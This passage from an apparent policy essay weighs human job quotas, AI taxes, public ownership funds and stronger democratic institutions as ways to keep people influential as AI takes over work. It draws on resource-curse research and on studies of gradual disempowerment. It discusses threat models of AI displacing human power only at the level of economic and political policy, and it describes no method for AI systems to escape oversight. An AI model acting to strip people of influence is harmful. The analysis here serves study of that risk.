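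These studies do not settle the matter, because they deal with robots that replace some workers and measure the value of a tax only by its effect on people's incomes and welfare. Someone who wants a human share to preserve influence could reasonably accept a higher cost. But the difference between 4% and 180% is so large that they would have to value influence very highly.

An argument for still fixing the quantity of human work comes from *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), in which the economist Martin Weitzman compared price rules with quantity rules when a regulator is unsure of firms' costs. A quantity rule guarantees the amount but not the cost, and is better when falling slightly short would do great harm. In the model, a subsidy of 0.90 for each human unit brings the cost of using people down to 0.10, the same as AI. If AI's cost then fell to 0.09, firms would stop hiring people, while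 a quota would keep the human share at 20%. A quota therefore makes more sense if human skills or bargaining power would collapse once human work fell below some minimum. If every job is worth about the same, fixing the cost is better.

### Taxing AI to pay for human work

A government could also let firms use unlimited AI, tax the product and spend the revenue on people. Suppose buyers want 1,000 units under either policy, AI costs 0.10 per unit, and the tax is 0.20 per unit sold.

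| | 20% human share | Tax spent on hiring people elsewhere | Tax paid out as cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| People receive | 200 in wages | 200 in wages | 200 in cash |
| Extra human work | None | 200 units | None, but people keep their time |
| Saving per unit from cheating | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Who chooses the recipients | Firms | The government | Nobody, if everyone qualifies |

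The tax costs slightly more than the human share, but it pays for 200 units of work that the economy would not otherwise have, such as nursing or live concerts. Under the human share, people put the same effort into replacing AI work worth 20.

Firms have just as much reason to evade the tax, but it is easier to check because an inspector needs to know only how many units a firm sold. A tax on AI work alone would give firms a reason to pass off AI work as human, and the inspector would face the same problem as under a quota. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) proposes such a tax on each task a firm automates, because workers who lose their jobs buy less from every firm, and the firm that dismissed them bears only part of the loss. The paper acknowledges that a government would need to observe how much each firm automates, though records of AI purchases may help.

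The form of the tax matters a great deal as AI gets cheaper. A tax of 200% on AI's cost raises 0.20 a unit when AI costs 0.10 but only 0.02 when it costs 0.01. A share of revenue can shrink in the same way if competition forces prices down along with costs.

A tax on everything people buy avoids this, because buyers who save money on one product spend much of it on others. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) favour such a tax while people are still the main consumers, and calculate that a rate of about 37.5% could replace all current US taxes. A broad tax would also do less damage than a heavy charge on a few products, since the harm from a tax tends to grow with the square of its rate. By that rule, an 18% tax on ten products of equal size does about a tenth of the harm of a 180% tax on one of them.

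Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services only when consumers buy them, because taxing the computers and robots that firms use would discourage investment. Growiec and colleagues put more weight on taxing capital, including computers and robots, because they expect income to go to capital. They admit that owners could move their capital to tax havens unless governments cooperated. There is little practical experience with such taxes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites an evaluation which suggested that South Korea's "robot tax" may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs, but that policy was a change to a tax credit for investment in automation.

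Economists also disagree about whether people should have to work for the money. Growiec and colleagues find that using capital tax revenue to fund a basic income reduces inequality more than using it to subsidise labour, which would give nothing to people without jobs. Korinek and Lockwood cite research by Korinek and Megan Juelfs showing that a government should make payments conditional on work if work has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as social connections or political stability. Otherwise, people are better off receiving the cash and choosing for themselves whether to work. By this standard, higher pay alone cannot justify a human share, because cash payments could provide the same income.

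## Would protected jobs and airtime preserve human influence?

If cash can provide people with the same income, the main reason left to require human work is to preserve their influence. A sceptic would argue that a mandate can't do that. People have influence because institutions need them. A mandate replaces this need with a legal duty, and a legal duty lasts only while someone has the power to defend it. People would therefore lose the mandate at about the same time as the influence it was meant to protect.

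No government has yet run without its people's work, but some get most of their money without it.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that powerful organisations look after people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten those in power. If AI did the work, the taxes and profits would no longer depend on people. Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals end up poorer or worse governed than others. A government funded by oil or minerals has little reason to pay for schools. They expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because AI will not run out and could also replace the officials and soldiers whom an oil state still has to employ.

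They also suggest judging whether this is happening by the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A country that relied on AI companies as heavily as those two rely on oil would be in danger.

Evidence from oil supports part of the argument. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, found that no country with a high oil income had successfully become democratic since 1960. He also cites Ahmadov, who combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy.

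Some political scientists doubt that the link between oil and autocracy is causal. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo used records going back to 1800 and accounted for lasting differences between countries, and the link disappeared or even reversed. Ross and a co-author replied that oil began to protect autocrats only after the 1970s, when governments took over foreign oil companies and collected the money themselves. Accounting for that change brings the link back, even in Haber and Menaldo's data. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (2021), Smith and Waldner argue that a particular series of events in the Middle East and North Africa has been mistaken for a worldwide pattern.

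If Ross is right about the 1970s, it matters who collects the money. A government that taxed AI heavily would be in much the same position as an oil state after nationalisation. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI use, partly to prevent disempowerment, and argues that governments must pass it before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. But the tax would itself make governments less dependent on citizens' work.

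The evidence is much weaker for countries that are already democracies. Ross reports that some studies find oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and others find it contributes to their collapse in poorer countries. Norway had fair elections and competent officials before it found oil. Windfalls can still make elected politicians worse. When Brazilian towns received more money from the federal government, auditors found more corruption and the candidates for mayor were less educated. A democracy that lived on AI revenue might be more likely to end up with complacent politicians than with a dictator.

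#### Rulers who fear their people

*Position* names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as resource-rich states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Oman. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had a similar resource income per person and was also ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

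Eibl and Hertog think rebellion explains the difference. When an organised mass movement tries to overthrow an oil-rich government, the government has a reason to win people over and the money to do it. In oil-rich countries that faced such a movement, secondary-school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in those that did not.

Rulers may therefore provide for people they fear as well as people they need. Drago and Laine doubt that fear would be enough once governments had AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. Eibl and Hertog are more optimistic about how long the benefits last, because cutting a welfare programme gives opponents an issue to organise around.

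But Omanis got clinics and schools without getting control of the government. According to Eibl and Hertog, oil-rich rulers prefer welfare to representative institutions because welfare lets them keep control of policy.

Saudi Arabia's hiring quota may be a similar case. The government introduced it in June 2011, a few months after uprisings had removed the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt. Youth unemployment was reason enough for the quota, so the timing is only weak evidence that the uprisings prompted it. Still, the state relies largely on oil revenue and requires companies to employ its citizens, which makes it about as close as any country has come to an AI-funded state with a mandated human share of jobs. Saudis have gained jobs from the quota, but they still cannot elect a national legislature.

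People who earn wages and pay tax on them may watch their government more closely than people who live on payments from it. Ross describes a field experiment by Paler in the Blora district of Indonesia, in which a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor public officials more, while a "windfall" treatment did not. One experiment in one district is thin evidence, but it suggests that paid work could preserve a habit of oversight even if the government didn't need the tax revenue.

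### Strikes by workers whom the law requires

How much power a law gives the workers it requires depends on what it lets their employer do when they strike.

A levy on companies that operate without their required human staff raises money for human work elsewhere, but it also limits what those staff can win by striking. Suppose an insurer pays its required staff $1.2 million a month, and its AI system could do all their work. If the insurer may not operate without them, a strike puts its whole income at risk. If the law instead lets it pay a levy of $2 million a month for the missing workers, it can keep operating with AI during a strike. It would save the $1.2 million in wages, so the strike would cost it only $800,000 a month.

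The law would also require human workers, but not those particular workers. If AI had left many others without work, the insurer could replace the strikers quickly, unless the job took rare skills or the law banned replacements. A legislature could suspend the requirement until the strike ended, and the more harm the strike did, the more voters would support the suspension. Congress imposed arbitration to prevent a rail strike in 1963, when railways still needed most of their crews.

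Most strikes are about pay and conditions, so they mainly give workers influence over their employer. A human share would do more to protect political influence if it covered work that the government itself relies on. A minimum number of human police, soldiers and election officials would preserve people's ability to refuse a ruler's orders more directly than a minimum number of human songwriters would. But the rule would have to require that people do the work, not just that they are employed. If one officer commands a thousand drones, the government needs only that officer to obey, however many other people it employs.

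### Influence through airtime

Songwriters have a different kind of influence because they can change what other people think. A content quota could preserve some of this influence if audiences actually heard the protected work.

Human work might not need most of the airtime to be influential. People have limited hours to listen and watch, and a small share of the money spent on culture may be enough to fill those hours with things they enjoy. If so, human writers with 10% of the budget could still compete with AI systems with 90%, provided that people could find the human work. But people's tastes depend partly on what they already hear. An audience that grew up on AI-made songs might not look for anything else, which is a reason to protect the prominence of human work as well as its supply.

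If the concern is who shapes public opinion, music is also an odd place to start, because news and political discussion matter more. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites research by Bai and colleagues showing that conversations with AI can change voters' preferences on contested political issues. A human quota for news and political discussion would be harder to defend, because a government that decides which political speech counts as human could use that power to silence its critics. Broadcasters could also meet the quota easily by having a human presenter read an AI system's script.

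### Who would defend the rule?

A protected group has good reasons to fight for its protection. Suppose a human share gives 100,000 workers an extra $20,000 a year each, and 50 million customers pay for it. Each customer loses $40 a year, and few people would campaign over that, but each worker could lose a large part of their salary if the protection ended. This helps explain how the British Musicians' Union kept records off the radio for decades while listeners asked for more of them, and why Canadian music groups still defend the radio quotas.

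The companies that have to pay under such rules are organised too. In Canada, streaming companies and the American ambassador lobbied against the spending rules, and the government dropped them before they took effect. AI companies would probably be at least as powerful.

A lobby also defends its own members, who may be a small part of the public. British musicians' representatives bargained for orchestras, and American railway unions did much better for senior firemen than for new ones. A lobby of protected professionals might preserve its members' jobs for decades without giving anyone else more say over AI.

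Voters could also defend the rule, whether or not anyone needs their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet elected governments are usually reluctant to cut pensions. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a legal form for AI agents, similarly argues that the protections against many kinds of disempowerment will be political, because people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The sceptic would reply that governments respect votes partly because workers and soldiers could otherwise make the country ungovernable. Pensioners benefit from that threat without making it themselves.

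Property, pensions and elections are also legal arrangements that somebody has to defend, so if the sceptic's point about legal duties made a human share worthless, it would make these alternatives worthless too. The choice among all of these depends on which would be hardest to take away and how much people could do before they lost it.

### What the time would be for

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Depending on AI for a while or delegating decisions to it is not enough. By this definition, a human share that lasted 15 years could prevent permanent disempowerment if it left people better able to recover control afterwards.

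Human influence depends partly on practical skill. If nobody knows how to run a power grid or a payment system without the AI that normally runs it, a government cannot switch the AI off without losing the service. A human share could keep people in practice, provided they did some of the work without AI.

Other tasks need legislation while voters still have leverage, such as spreading ownership of AI companies and creating a tax that keeps its value as AI gets cheaper. Researchers would also have more time to find out whether AI systems reliably do what people intend before the systems took over more work.

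A required human share that keeps people earning wages may make other reforms seem less urgent, and the protected workers might prefer to extend the requirement. A legislature could guard against this by creating a public ownership fund in the same law and letting the required share fall only as the fund reached set targets. Companies that wanted the share to fall would then have a reason to support the fund.

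### Competition between countries

A country with a human share may fall behind countries without one, as Kulveit and colleagues warn, but how far depends on how much growth it gives up. Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size, and the first, which has a human share, grows by 2% a year. If the second grows by 3%, the first economy will be 86% as large as the second after 15 years. If the second grows by 12%, the first will be only a quarter as large, and the country may struggle to defend itself or set the terms on which it trades.

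A government could limit the loss by requiring human work only where foreigners cannot easily compete. The ratings in this table are rough judgements based on the assumption that employers are not allowed to use AI to cover for strikers.

| Work | Competition from abroad | Effect of a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded music and software | High, since people can download them from anywhere | Small, for the same reason |
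| Insurance and banking | Moderate, since foreign firms usually need a licence | Large |
| Schools and childcare | Low | Large while parents have jobs to go to |
| Railways, ports and electricity | Low | Very large |
| Courts and police | Low | Very large |
| Armed forces | High, from military rivals | Very large |

Quotas for recorded music are common, but a human share there does badly on both durability and leverage. Railways, electricity, courts and police look much better, because a human share could last longer and would give workers real leverage. Schools are less secure than they look. Drago and Laine accept that parents may go on wanting human teachers, but point out that a government with no need for educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. A teachers' strike would also do less damage if most parents were already at home.

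Requiring a human share even in sheltered industries would affect exporters, because they buy electricity, transport and legal services. If these made up a quarter of an exporter's costs and a human share doubled their price, its total costs would rise by 25%. The armed forces are the hardest case, since the check on rulers is most valuable there and the pressure to automate is strongest. Rival countries could agree to keep the same minimum of human soldiers, but each would want proof that the others were complying, which would be hard to get.

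### If the critics are right

Some critics think humans would keep their power without protected jobs or airtime. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, accepts that wages may disappear but expects people to go on owning capital. AI could invest it for them, and governments could tax anything AI systems earned for themselves. The notes treat it as a more likely danger that a few owners, executives and officials will end up with nearly all the power. They guess that this outcome, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is ten times as likely as everyone losing power to AI that works as intended.

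If that is right, a human share would do little for humanity's total power, but it could affect how people divide that power. Workers in the protected jobs could strike against the owners of AI, whom people without capital would have few other ways to pressure. The share would need to cover ordinary workers for this to help, since reserving board seats for humans would only protect people who were already powerful.

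However, reserving decisions for people could do harm. According to the notes, refusing to hand decisions to trustworthy and more capable AI might be a grave mistake. If such AI existed, reserving a share of medical diagnoses for people would cause avoidable deaths.

The writer also expects people to notice gradual disempowerment and deal with it as it develops, possibly with AI's help. That is a reasonable argument against an expensive mandate now, but it assumes that people will still be able to act when the problem becomes obvious. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of economic, cultural and political influence to reinforce one another, which could make it harder to act later. A mandate that companies already exceed would cost little in the meantime.

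Bales makes a more basic objection in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Showing that AI systems would gain vast power does not show that people would lose theirs, and few writers have argued for that extra step. This is a problem for any target that measures people's share of a total. If AI systems started a million new businesses that affected no one's life, the human share of the economy would fall even though people could still do everything they could before. A falling share matters much less if the new businesses don't affect people's land, energy and laws, so the ability to strike or veto is a better test of influence than a percentage.

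#### Would people really stay passive?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues' account for including only feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people who lose jobs or freedom to AI will organise, and thinks they are unlikely to become powerless without at least attempting to revolt. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to current strikes over AI in the creative industries. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. He also expects the European Union to be better placed than the United States to absorb job losses because it has stronger employment protections.

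This criticism is fair, since Kulveit and colleagues say relatively little about resistance. But Jedlička's examples are less reassuring than his argument needs. He admits that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact, and the machines spread anyway. Resistance makes the future less predictable, but that does not mean people would keep their influence. Jedlička also accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order.

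On his account, a human share would be useful mainly for keeping the peace. He lists protected roles and redistribution among the measures that could prevent people who lose out because of AI from forming a movement hostile to those who depend on it. Avoiding violence is a considerable benefit, but these measures could also reduce people's influence. A government would most want to satisfy the skilled workers who are best able to organise, and once they had secure jobs, everyone else would lose their most effective allies. Welfare in Oman similarly weakened support for the rebels without giving Omanis control of policy.

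### Ownership and votes as alternatives

Broad ownership of AI companies would give people an income that did not depend on employers needing them, but it takes a long time to build. Suppose a government puts 3% of gross domestic income into a public fund every year, and the fund's return exceeds economic growth by three percentage points. After 15 years, the fund would be worth about 56% of a year's gross domestic income. If it then paid out 5% of its value annually, people would receive 2.8% of gross domestic income. Pay and benefits for American employees now make up about half.

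Norway's oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Paying out 3% a year could give each person about $9,000 annually, but the fund took a huge windfall and about three decades to build. A government could build one faster by requiring AI companies to issue new shares to the public, which their current owners would resist.

Small payments may also be worse than none. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that sharing a large part of a country's oil wealth can prevent political violence, while sharing a small part can trigger it, and that paying people directly prevents violence best. AI revenue may work differently, since rebels cannot seize a software company as easily as an oil field.

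Ownership provides income more reliably than influence. Someone with a millionth of a company's shares cannot change its decisions, and selling them does the company no direct harm because somebody else buys them. If the government manages the shares, people have to influence the government first. The British king shows how far formal ownership of power can drift from its use, since officials still collect taxes in his name that he has no say in spending. (English kings did not lose their power quietly, however. Parliament's side executed one in 1649, and another fled the country in 1688.)

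Stronger democratic institutions would protect human influence more directly than protected jobs and airtime, and with much less human work. A few hundred citizens could set the rules for millions of machine decisions. Similarly, reserving seats for women on Indian village councils changed what the councils built, though the women didn't have to do the construction themselves. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* proposes using AI to help far more people take part in democratic discussions, but acknowledges that people who let AI form their opinions may become worse at reasoning for themselves. It recommends that people check what the AI produces, that the AI offer several options rather than one, and that its use be voluntary. Without such limits, a citizens' assembly that approved an AI system's summary of its views could have as little influence as a clerk who approves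 insurance claims without reviewing them.
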